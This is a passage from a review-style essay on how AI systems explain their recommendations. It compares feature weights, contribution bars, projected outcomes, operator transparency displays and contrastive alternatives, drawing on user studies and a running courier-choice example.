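A computer can find the set by adding up the advantages from largest to smallest and stopping when the sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. Compared with courier B, courier A's only disadvantage is price, at 0.12. Its advantage in delivery time is 0.14, which is enough by itself, so the minimal sufficient explanation is "delivery time". Compared with courier C, A has advantages of 0.35 for damage risk and 0.12 for time, and a disadvantage of 0.09 for price. Either advantage would be enough by itself, and the rule for breaking ties picks the larger one, damage risk. The explanation for choosing A therefore depends on which courier the customer is comparing it with.

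An explanation that lists only advantages is a poor basis for checking a recommendation, because a customer who reads "delivery time" doesn't learn that A costs $40 more. Juozapaitis and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a second set, the disadvantages that make all the listed advantages necessary. They add up all the listed advantages except the smallest, then find the fewest disadvantages that outweigh that total. For the couriers, time is the only listed advantage, so the total is 0 and price alone outweighs it. The full explanation becomes "faster, although more expensive".

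Even this version omits the sizes of the bars, so the customer can't tell that the decision was close. The set is also sufficient only under the system's weights. Someone who cares twice as much about price would need a different courier and a different explanation. Both papers demonstrate the method with the researchers' own case studies, so they don't show how ordinary readers would interpret it.

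### Global importance compared with contributions

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) comes closest to testing weights against contributions. It compared participants who saw one set of figures for the whole model (feature importance) with participants who saw separate figures for each case (feature contributions). Other groups saw similar past cases, changes to the case that would have altered the prediction, or no explanation, but no group saw projected outcomes.

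The experiment used two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. Wang and Yin wanted people to feel they knew more about one subject than the other. In a pilot, 83% said they knew more about the same subject, almost certainly reoffending. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final one. The model's confidence was high in some cases and low in others.

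Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations improved people's understanding of the model, helped them notice when its predictions were uncertain, and led them to trust it when trust was warranted. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that contributions met more of these goals than the other explanations did on the familiar task, but that many of the explanations met none on the unfamiliar task. The journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, covers three experiments and reports that contributions kept their advantage on familiar tasks when the model was complex.

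One likely reason is that a global list looks the same in all 32 cases, so it can't help anyone tell a good prediction from a bad one. Contributions change from case to case, and bars that nearly cancel out indicate a close decision. The advantage on the familiar task also makes sense, because people need some idea of what matters in a case before they can question a bar. For example, someone who knows nothing about forests has no reason to doubt a long bar for soil type.

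As in the apartment experiments, participants were predicting facts and had no occasion to compare the model's weights with their own priorities. The result therefore doesn't show that weight tables work poorly for recommendations.

Better-placed trust also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions over those they made without the AI, and led people to rely too much on wrong predictions. The paper describes this as consistent with earlier work, including Wang and Yin's. Example-based explanations reduced over-reliance.

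People may also overestimate what they learn from contributions. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers a spreadsheet-like display of Shapley values. Participants used explanations of individual cases to try to work out how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

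### Reading an agent's priorities from reward bars

The results for reward bars are more positive. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments that tested whether people could identify an agent's preferences. In one, 127 people saw eight moments from each simulated car's driving on a highway, and in the other, 159 people saw five moments from each agent's play in the arcade game Pacman. For each pair of goals, participants then judged which one the agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent between them.

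Some groups saw each moment as a still image with reward bars, and the others saw a short video without bars. The researchers picked the moments at random for some groups. For others, they used HIGHLIGHTS, a program that summarizes behavior by picking moments when the choice of action makes a large difference to the predicted reward.

In both experiments, the groups with bars identified the agents' priorities better than the groups without them. The p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway and below 0.001 for Pacman. The groups with bars saw only still images, so the bars must have made up for the loss of the video. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a 2019 game experiment, tested reward bars and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that matter to the agent. It also found reward bars helpful.

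Adding the behavior summaries to the bars did not improve overall results in either experiment. Without bars, the summaries helped in Pacman but not in the highway experiment. They may help when an agent's priorities are close together. For example, one car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who had both bars and summaries judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those with bars and random moments, 26% for those with summaries alone and 18% for those with neither. But the margins of error for the 55% and 44% figures are wide and overlap, so the benefit of adding summaries to the bars is uncertain.

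A factor's contribution to the score can differ greatly from its weight. One Pacman agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, with no further weighting. Its behavior focused on normal pills, because the maze has so many of them that they add up to more reward. Someone who saw only a table of the point values would say that ghosts mattered most.

Septon and colleagues decided what each Pacman agent preferred by watching its Q-values and actions over several full games. The bars display Q-values, so people who saw them were shown some of the information used to decide the correct answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been too well suited to the task. The highway experiment is better evidence because its correct answers came from the rewards the researchers had set for each car.

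Close cases remained difficult even with the bars. For the Pacman agent that preferred ghosts, the bars for ghosts and normal pills were nearly the same length. Ghosts were correctly put first by 31% of people who saw bars and summaries and 20% of people who saw bars and random moments. Guessing evenly among the three possible answers would have given 33%.

The agents in both experiments also learned through HRA, the method that wrongly predicted gold in Juozapaitis and colleagues' grid. Septon and colleagues checked that a highway agent trained this way earned about as much reward as an ordinary one, but that doesn't prove that each bar is an accurate forecast. Participants answered questions only about the agents' priorities, so the experiments would not have revealed whether inaccurate bars misled them about what the agent would do next.

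### Tables, bar charts and text with the same content

A graph of contributions gives information that a weight table doesn't, and it shows that information as bars. Any advantage over the table might come from either difference. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to present the same information in different forms.

Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, tested roughly this kind of explanation with hotels. Their 170 participants chose from a list of 30 recommended hotels, each with an explanation based on the percentages of positive and negative comments about features such as its rooms, staff and location. There were six groups, one for each combination of format (table, bar chart or text) and interactivity (whether participants could click through to more detail, including excerpts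 from reviews).

Whether the explanation was a table, a bar chart or text made no significant difference to how people rated the system or its explanations. On a five-point scale, the average rating for explanation quality was 4.10 for the table, 4.07 for the bar chart and 3.98 for the text. Being able to click through made a small but significant difference, raising the average from 3.92 to 4.17. People who tend to decide by intuition seemed more satisfied with bar charts than with text, but this result was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

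The form of the explanation did seem to affect what people looked at. Among those who could click through, about half of those shown a table or a bar chart opened the page on what reviewers had reported about a feature, compared with fewer than 4% of those shown text. The layout of the links may have contributed, because a link inside a sentence is easier to miss than a button beside a bar.

These bars showed shares of opinion, not points in a score, and participants rated the explanations without being tested on whether they understood them. The experiment did not show that people like an explanation more because it is a bar chart, and it does not show whether bars make errors easier to find. The null result on ratings may also not hold for other displays. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* that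 the choice of visual representation strongly affected people's trust in a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories.

### Errors that leave the graph looking normal

A reader can check that the bars add up to the total, but this catches only mistakes in the addition. If the graph is based on a wrong forecast for courier A, its bars still add up and it looks as tidy as a correct graph.

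A minimal sufficient explanation at least shows the customer which forecast matters. If delivery time is the only reason for choosing A, the customer can ask how many days the system assumed, which the graph doesn't show.

The bars sometimes expose a bad forecast. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that the bars included gold for walking into a wall, and they knew from the map that this would not produce any. They could judge the forecast because each bar stood for a concrete event. A customer would find it much harder to judge whether 0.18 points for a courier's speed is accurate.

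Designers can also show uncertainty in the graph when they know an input is unreliable. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) compare ordinary contribution graphs with versions that show the uncertainty or play down the uncertain inputs. For courier A, a forecast of "2 days, give or take one" would turn the bar for time into a range from 0.16 to 0.20 and the total into a range from 0.73 to 0.77. At the bottom of that range, courier A ties with courier B, which is useful for the user to know. But the range covers only the uncertainty the designer has allowed for, so a strike that nobody has entered into the system would not widen it.

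## Projected outcomes of following the recommendation

How the system makes a forecast affects both how likely the forecast is to miss something like the strike at courier A's depot and how likely a reader is to spot the mistake.

### How systems produce projections

The most compact projection is an expected total for each goal. The system predicts how much each step of a plan will add to goal k, then sums the predictions:

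J_k = E[g_k(1) + g_k(2) + … + g_k(T)]

Here g_k(t) is the amount that step t adds to the total, such as dollars spent or number of collisions, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that might happen. These totals can stay in days or dollars, while reward bars show predicted totals in points.

An average doesn't show how much the outcome varies. Suppose courier B always takes 9 days, while courier A takes 2 days normally and 10 if there is a strike, which happens one time in eight. A's expected time is 7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 10 = 3 days, although no parcel ever takes 3 days. A customer who needs the parcel within a week should choose A, which meets that deadline seven times in eight, because B never does. A customer with a nine-day deadline should choose B, because A misses it one time in eight. If only the averages are shown, A looks safer for both customers.

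A simulated trajectory shows the steps as well as the totals. Some learning agents have a world model, which predicts how the world will change when the agent acts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) writes this model as Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. To simulate a plan, the system draws a next state, picks the next action, and repeats. The user then sees a video, a route on a map or a series of images, much like the outcome videos in Amitai and colleagues' highway study.

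Small errors in a world model build up over a long simulation. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets an entire 50-step trajectory right only 36% of the time. A single trajectory also shows only one possible outcome. If a plan has a one-in-ten chance of a collision, nine videos out of ten will show no collision.

The forecast for a rejected option may be less accurate than the forecast for the recommended one. An agent learns its world model largely from the situations it encounters, and it seldom encounters those that follow from actions it avoids. Singh and colleagues note that the model has to predict well in these rarely visited situations too, and that world models tend to forget details that don't affect the agent's own behavior. Videos of the two forecasts can look equally sharp even if the agent has learned from thousands of examples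 for one option and almost none for the other.

A system can describe personal consequences without simulating them. *Concentrating on the Impact*, the recipe and apartment study, used a prewritten sentence for each feature value, and the system picked the sentences that fitted the user's stated preferences. A user who wanted to lose weight might read that the calories and fat in a dish "will support you in losing weight".

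That sentence rewords a fact about the recipe as a prediction about the person. Whether the prediction comes true depends on everything else the person eats, which the system has no data on. *Concentrating on the Impact* advises including only the consequences that matter to the user. This keeps the text short, but a person with high blood pressure can't check a recipe's effect on it if the designer wrote no sentence about salt. The explanations did include some drawbacks, such as telling parents that their children would have to share bedrooms.

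### Personal consequences of recipes and apartments

The study compared these sentences with ordinary content-based explanations, which describe an item's features. Of its 114 participants, 63 considered a recipe and 51 considered an apartment.

The consequences came in two wordings. The motivating wording stated a benefit, such as enough energy for the user's activity level, while the avoiding wording stated a harm the item would not cause, such as less energy than the user needs.

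| Average result | Motivating | Avoiding | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to decide, recipes | 130.5 | 138.8 | 147.5 |
| Seconds to decide, apartments | 132.9 | 125.7 | 173.1 |
| Seconds to decide, both | 131.6 | 133.0 | 159.3 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Perceived transparency (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Rating from the explanation minus rating from the full description | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

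The only significant difference in time was for recipes, where people decided faster with the motivating wording than with either alternative. The gap of more than 40 seconds for apartments was not significant, and with about 17 people per wording, a few slow readers could have produced it. *Concentrating on the Impact* gives only averages for satisfaction and transparency, so the differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points may be due to chance.

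People were faster with the consequence texts even though these were longer (338 to 749 characters, compared with 186 to 524), perhaps because they had less to work out. Someone who reads that a dish provides enough energy doesn't have to compare grams of protein with a daily requirement, but also can't notice if that comparison is wrong.

The lower transparency ratings, if they are real, make sense because an explanation based on consequences describes what the item will do for the person but not how the system chose it.

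The last row of the table is the study's closest measure of decision quality. For every format, ratings based on the explanation were close to ratings based on the full description. The largest overestimate, 0.4 points, came from the motivating wording for apartments, where the texts read a little like advertising. The largest underestimate, 0.6 points, came from content-based explanations of recipes. All the consequences followed from the items' real features, so the study can't show whether people would notice a false consequence.

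Participants also rated the importance of each consequence. For apartments, they rated monthly cost above distance to the center, the garden, the parking spot and the number of bedrooms. For recipes, they rated preparation time above cuisine and difficulty. A designer who has to shorten the list of consequences could start from such ratings, but an average is a poor guide for a family that needs bedrooms for four children.

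### The situation-awareness transparency model

The most developed research on projected outcomes studies people who supervise unmanned vehicles. Much of it uses a three-level model from the US Army Research Laboratory, set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

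- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, the chance of success and any uncertainty about the forecast.

For the courier, "send it with A" is level 1, a table of weights or a graph of contributions is level 2, and "it should arrive in 2 days" is level 3.

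Chen and colleagues describe several ways to display level 3. One shows a vehicle's fuel as a grid of blocks, with a red line at the level where the vehicle has to refuel. When the agent proposes a plan, the blocks that the plan would use light up, and any that fall below the line turn red. The operator doesn't have to do any arithmetic to see the projected amount and whether it crosses the limit.

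Greater trust is not the aim of the model, because a transparent display of an unreliable agent should lower trust.

The levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Bhaskara (2017) reports in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that nobody had yet tested an explanation by outcomes alone. The experiments she reviewed added projections to a display that already contained reasoning.

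### What the operator experiments displayed

The levels are broad, so two experiments can use the same label for different information. "Reasoning" can mean weights, constraints or a sentence of text, and level 3 includes both forecasts and uncertainty. Bhaskara's review covers five studies from 2015 and 2016, including two by Wright and colleagues and one by Selkowitz and colleagues.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), the most cited of the five, asked people to send unmanned vehicles on missions. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) is a similar study that first appeared in 2016. The table also includes *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a monitoring experiment that used the same kind of ground vehicle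 as Selkowitz and colleagues.

| Experiment | Display of "reasoning" | What fuller displays added | Time | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Text, and a wheel with wedges for speed, coverage and other factors | Uncertainty | No difference | No difference |
| Stowers and colleagues | Weights of four factors, and text about each plan | Projected success of each plan, then uncertainty | Longer | No significant increase |
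| Wright and colleagues (2015) | Text boxes and a bar graph | Projected effect of a route on total resources | Longer with reasoning in one of two experiments, but no longer still with projections | No result given |
| Wright and colleagues (2016) | A short text reason, such as dense fog | Age of the information | No difference | No difference |
| Boyce and colleagues | Zones on a map that would help or endanger the vehicle | Projected resources and uncertainty | Not measured | No difference |
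| Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) | An icon | Projected resource use, then uncertainty | No result given | No difference |

### Choosing between two plans

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight. Bhaskara reports separate rates for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The rates below for the basic plan come from the increases she gives.

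| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plus reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plus reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who always accepted the agent's recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time. The last column is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often the agent was right and wrong.

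Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice, called sensitivity or d′, from a general lean towards accepting or rejecting, called bias. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* explains both measures. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people accept wrong advice as often as right advice. From the averages in the table, d′ is about 0.8 with the basic plan, 1.6 with reasoning and 2.1 with uncertainty as well. The lean towards accepting grew slightly when the display added reasoning and roughly halved when it added uncertainty. These are rough figures, because a proper analysis would calculate d′ for each participant.

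This is good evidence that the displays helped, but not that projected outcomes did. The fullest display added statements, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain, but it had no separate forecast of what each plan would achieve.

The agent made errors because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent and intelligence reports. Participants received messages of this kind during the task, so a display of what the agent had considered could help them see what it had missed. Because the supporting information on the display was always accurate, the experiment did not test whether people can spot a wrong forecast.

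Stowers and colleagues come closer to testing projections. According to Bhaskara, the simplest display in the 2016 version showed how heavily the agent weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, along with a short text about each plan. A fuller display added each plan's projected success on those four factors and a sentence saying, for example, that one vehicle should arrive the quickest. The fullest display also showed uncertainty.

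People accepted correct advice least often when they saw only the weights and text, and most often with the fullest display, which included the projections. But the 2016 version gave no statistics for that difference, so the projections may have had no effect. The 2020 article describes the conditions differently, as basic information, then reasoning, then uncertainty. It reports that with more information, people performed better and judged better when to trust the advice, but took longer to respond.

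Projections may have done some harm in Wright and colleagues' 2015 experiments, in which participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and tried to save resources. In the second experiment, participants used less fuel when they saw reasoning than when they saw only the basic display, but those who also saw a graph of projected resource use used more fuel than those who saw reasoning alone. This last difference did not appear in battery use or in the first experiment, so the fuel result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

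Wright and colleagues' 2016 experiment shows that one extra fact can undo the benefit of an explanation, though the experiment involved no projections. Participants guided a convoy with help from an agent that was right 66% of the time, according to *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*. Bhaskara reports that a short reason for each route change led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations. That benefit disappeared when the display also showed how old the information was. To Wright and colleagues, the extra detail seemed to create ambiguity, since a participant has to decide whether an hour-old report of fog still counts.

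### Watching a vehicle without making a choice

In a study by Boyce and colleagues, 45 students watched a small vehicle cross a map and answered questions about it. One group of 15 saw only the current state of the vehicle's battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. Another group also saw zones with shelling, difficult terrain or jammed signals, and the corresponding safe zones. The last group saw all of this plus icons showing the resources the vehicle was expected to have at the end of the route, with faded zones to mark uncertainty.

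The projections had no measurable benefit. On the questions that all groups could answer, average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. Across a wider set of questions, the group with projections did not differ from the group with zones alone (p = 0.978). When asked which part of the display they found useful, 12 people in the group with projections picked the current status icon, 3 picked the zones and none picked the projected status icon.

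The questions may explain this. They covered matters such as which resources were currently in good condition, which had fallen last and what hazard the vehicle had just passed, but not what state the vehicle would be in at the end of the route. Participants also had no decision to make, so they could not act on information about the future.

Selkowitz and colleagues asked participants about projected outcomes in their 2016 study. Bhaskara reports that the group shown projections scored higher on these questions than groups given less information, and also scored higher on questions about the agent's reasoning than the group shown reasoning alone. The first result is partly due to participants being able to read the answers off the screen. The second is more interesting, because a forecast of heavy fuel use can help explain why an agent is taking a detour.

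### Weights alone against weights, calculations and projected impact

A later, much larger experiment in Australia made a comparison closer to the choice between a weight table and a fuller explanation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose vehicles for 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one plan and was right 75% of the time. Participants could accept that plan or take the alternative.

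In the low-transparency half, participants saw the importance the adviser assigned to each vehicle capability, in effect a set of weights. In the high-transparency half, they also saw how it made its calculations, which environmental factors it included, and the projected effects of those factors on both plans. With the fuller display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload, trusted the adviser more and found it easier to use.

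This experiment seems to come closest to comparing weights with contributions and outcomes shown together. But the fuller display kept the weights and added both calculations and projections, so we can't tell which addition helped. It also covered both plans, and the contrast between them may have helped by itself.

The task had a correct answer, which depended on the vehicles' capabilities, their weightings and the environment. Participants could check whether the adviser had combined these properly. But they had no priorities of their own to compare with the weights, as in the apartment-price experiments. The mission descriptions on the screen were there only for realism and did not affect which vehicle was best.

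The main result replicates earlier experiments from the same research group (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023; Tatasciore and Loft, 2024). In those experiments, higher transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong, but it also made them more inclined to agree with the advice. Most of the improvement came from accepting right advice rather than rejecting wrong advice.

Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants in advance how reliable the automation would be. Higher transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants who expected high reliability may not have examined the display closely enough.

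However, Tatasciore and colleagues report that in one experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), higher transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and made them worse at telling it from right advice. Reviews, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), still associate transparency with more accurate use of advice and no increase in time or workload. But these reviews cover transparency in general, which may not include a projected outcome.

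### What a display of uncertainty adds

Mercado and colleagues' result suggests that showing uncertainty helps people reject wrong advice, since the rate of correct rejections rose from 67% to 81% when the display included it. But in Selkowitz and colleagues' study, adding uncertainty to projections did not further improve situation awareness or trust. In the 2016 version of Stowers and colleagues' study, the display with uncertainty had the lowest usability ratings, though these were again reported without statistics.

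Part of the disagreement may come from which kind of uncertainty is displayed. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" identifies an input that an operator can investigate, while "The system is somewhat confident" indicates only that something may be wrong. For the courier, the first kind of message would be "we don't know whether the depot will be open", and a customer could phone to check.

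Tatasciore and colleagues tested the second kind of message. About half of their participants saw on every mission whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Overall, the message had no effect on accuracy, time, workload or trust. On missions where confidence was lower, however, participants who saw it rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, took longer and reported more workload.

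Tatasciore and colleagues also describe a 2006 study of aircraft icing in which pilots had a similar problem. Showing pilots the system's current confidence made them less likely to follow bad advice, but many reported that they always disagreed with the system when its confidence was low, even though it was sometimes right.

Chen and colleagues recommend ranges over numerical probabilities because people misread extreme values. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it changes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. They describe a 2013 air traffic control experiment in which colors and symbols showing the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than a single probability. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy, so here too a forecast contributed little once people could see what was uncertain.

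Chen and colleagues also advise military designers to state the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take more risks when a choice is about losses. But the two statements carry the same information, so a designer who picks one influences the decision. A customer might accept courier A when told it has "an 88% chance of arriving on time" and refuse it when told it has "a 12% chance of arriving late".

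### Images of the world that an agent expected

Singh and colleagues used projection for an unusual purpose, to explain why an agent had failed. They trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a simple video game. Then they moved, blocked or removed objects to make the agents fail, and asked 70 people to work out what had changed.

Their explanation starts from the action the agent should have taken. A world model predicts the state this action would have led to. A second model works backwards from that state, estimating Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), and generates an image of the state in which the agent would have chosen that action. If the agent walked past the spot where the stove used to be, the image might show the stove still there.

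The control group of 33 saw a video of the agent and four snapshots from its run. The other 37 also saw a generated image beside each snapshot. Participants answered by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

People who saw the generated images gave the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the control group. The advantage was largest when the researchers had moved an essential object (86% against 33%). When they had removed an object that the agent didn't need, 27% found the cause with the images and 3% without them. The group with images reported significantly less workload on the NASA-TLX and took about the same time per scenario (3.55 minutes against 3.68).

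These images show the conditions the agent's action depended on, not the projected outcomes of following its advice. The courier equivalent is "this forecast assumes that the depot is open". That statement could be very useful to a customer who knows about the strike, because whether "2 days" is right depends on the depot being open.

The control group had no explanation, so the experiment can't show whether images work better than reward bars or text. The images also made the task close to a spot-the-difference puzzle. People who saw them reported more trust, although every agent they had watched had gone wrong.

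### Why the workload results differ

Chen and colleagues expected level 3 to affect workload in both directions. Operators have more to read, which should increase their effort, but they don't have to calculate the projections themselves. Which effect is larger depends on what operators would have to do without the display.

In the study by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants had to combine capabilities, weights and environmental factors on every mission, and the fuller display did part of that work for them. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the control group had to guess what an agent had been looking for. The extra information reduced reported workload in both studies. In the study by Boyce and colleagues, participants had nothing to calculate, and the projections gave them more to look at. Their average workload scores were 38 with current status only, 37 with zones and 41 with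 projections, and did not differ significantly.

Small samples also produce many findings of "no difference". With 15 people per group and scores that varied as much as in Boyce and colleagues' study, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points but could easily miss one of 5 or 10. Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 people each use both displays for 100 missions, which makes small differences much easier to detect.

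A workload questionnaire can also miss a slowdown. Stowers and colleagues' participants took longer when they had more information but did not report significantly more workload. Mercado and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured workload both objectively and by questionnaire, and found no increase in either measure or in response time.

Lower workload isn't always an improvement, since accepting every recommendation takes very little effort. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, people reported more workload when the adviser's confidence was lower for a mission, but they also rejected more of its wrong advice.

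## Comparing the recommendation with the options it beat

A comparison with a rejected option, like the one in Tatasciore and colleagues' fuller display, can show customers what they would give up by accepting the recommendation, in units they already use. They can then test the system's priorities without seeing its weights.

### What a day costs

Courier A charges $40 more than courier B and delivers 7 days sooner, so a customer who chooses A pays $40 ÷ 7 = $5.71 for each day saved. The system recommends A because this is less than the $6.67 it assigns to a day. Customers can compare the $5.71 with what a day is worth to them. Difference bars show the same trade-off in points instead of dollars.

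This choice costs $5.71 for each day saved, which shows only that the system's weights make a day worth at least $5.71. A comparison with a faster courier can set an upper limit. Suppose courier D is as safe as A, charges $70 and takes 1 day. It scores 0.74, slightly less than A, because the weights don't justify paying $10 more to save one more day. Together, the two comparisons put the value of a day between $5.71 and $10.

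Anyone whose value lies in that range should choose A from these three couriers. A customer who would pay $9 a day disagrees with the system's weights but agrees with its recommendation. If that customer saw only the system's rate of $6.67, they might mistakenly take the gap as a reason to reject A.

The calculation is this simple only when two options differ in two ways. Courier C charges $30 less than A but takes 6 days longer and has an 8% risk of damage instead of 1%. The extra $30 for A buys both speed and safety, so customers have to value each before they can tell whether the price is fair.

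The rate is also only as accurate as the forecasts used to calculate it. If A actually takes 4 days, it saves 5 days at $8 each. A customer who would pay up to $7 per day saved would accept A based on the forecast but should reject it.

### Pareto-optimal alternatives

Some comparisons don't show what a customer prioritizes. If a courier with the same 1% risk as A charges $65 and takes 10 days, A is cheaper and faster, so every customer who likes low prices and quick delivery will prefer A. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A, B and D are Pareto-optimal, but this courier is not. Choosing between two Pareto-optimal options means accepting less of one thing to get more of another, unless the two are equal on every goal.

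It is easy to list a few couriers, but a building may have far too many possible routes to compare one by one. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, describe how to compute a few useful alternatives. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which actions can have uncertain results.) Their example is a robot that crosses a building and tries to limit its travel time, its collisions and its intrusions into private areas. It picks the route with the lowest weighted sum of the three. The method then takes each goal in turn:

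1. It sets a limit that improves on the recommended route's value for that goal, such as two minutes less travel time.
2. It solves the planning problem again under that limit, with the original weights on the other goals and a very small weight on this one.
3. If a route meets the limit, it becomes an alternative. If no route does better on that goal, the explanation states that the recommended route already has the best possible value.

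The small weight in step 2 breaks ties. Without it, the method could return a slower route when a faster one was equal in every other way.

The method would first look for a courier cheaper than A. Both B and C are cheaper, and it would pick B, which earns 0.49 points for time and damage risk together, compared with 0.16 for C. It would then find D as the faster option. No courier is safer than A, so there is no third alternative.

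The explanation describes each alternative's gains and losses and gives a reason for rejecting it. For B, it would read roughly, "You could save $40 with courier B, but your parcel would arrive 7 days later. The saving is not worth the delay." In one of Sukkerd and colleagues' examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If the routes are otherwise equal, the robot must weigh one collision at least as heavily as a 12.5-minute delay.

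Intrusiveness has no natural unit. The planner measures it in penalty points, but the total would mean nothing to most people. The explanation therefore counts the locations at each level of intrusiveness, for example five where the robot will be non-intrusive and two where it will be somewhat intrusive.

The designer also has to decide how much better the alternative must be. Suppose another courier charges $59 and takes two and a half days. If the limit is just below $60, the method picks this courier over B, and the comparison shows only that the system values a day at $2 or more. If the limit is $40, the method picks B, which gives a more informative comparison. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest a soft limit, which a route can exceed at a penalty, but leave open how to set the limit and the penalty. They mention that a user's question, such as "What could I get for under $30?", could supply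 the limit.

### Judging a robot's route

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations with 106 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and excluded seven who gave invalid answers to check questions. Each of the remaining 99 received a set of preferences in dollars, such as $1 for each second of travel time, and judged whether a robot's route was the best available under those preferences. Each participant judged three routes, for a total of 297 judgments. The robot's route was the best one in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with priorities different from the participant's.

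Everyone saw the robot's route on a map, along with its projected travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The 49 people in the control group saw nothing else. The other 50 also saw one to three alternatives, with the gains and losses of each and why the robot rejected it.

The odds of a correct judgment were 3.8 times higher for people who saw the alternatives (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The published regression also allows an estimate of how often people were right:

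log-odds of a correct judgment = 0.75 + 1.34a − 1.01m

Here a is 1 for people who saw alternatives and 0 for the others, and m is 1 if the robot had planned with different priorities and 0 if it had not. If x is the log-odds, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For a typical participant and a typical question, this gives:

| Correct judgments | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
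| Robot shared the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot had different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Sukkerd and colleagues write in their discussion that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the first row, the odds rise from about 2.1 to 8.1, while the probability of being right becomes only about 1.3 times as high. In the second row, the probability becomes about 1.7 times as high.

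In the second row, the control group had accurate projected outcomes but still did no better than chance. They accepted the wrong route about 56% of the time, compared with 25% for people who saw alternatives. This makes sense, because people can't tell from one route's outcomes whether a better route exists. All participants had to work out the total cost of the robot's route, but only those who saw alternatives had the figures to do the same for other routes.

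A cheaper alternative proves that the recommended route is wrong, but the recommendation can still be wrong when all of the one to three alternatives shown are more expensive. This may partly explain why people still missed a quarter of the wrong routes.

Seeing alternatives also raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Confidence was almost the same whether or not the robot's priorities matched the participant's, so people had little sense of when they were likely to be wrong.

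The experiment can't show which part of the explanation helped, because the alternatives always came with the robot's stated reasons. Participants also applied preferences that the researchers had given them in dollars, but few customers know what a second or a collision is worth to them. No group saw only the robot's weights. Its members could have compared the robot's dollar values with their own, but they would have had trouble telling whether a difference would change the best route.

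### When wishes conflict

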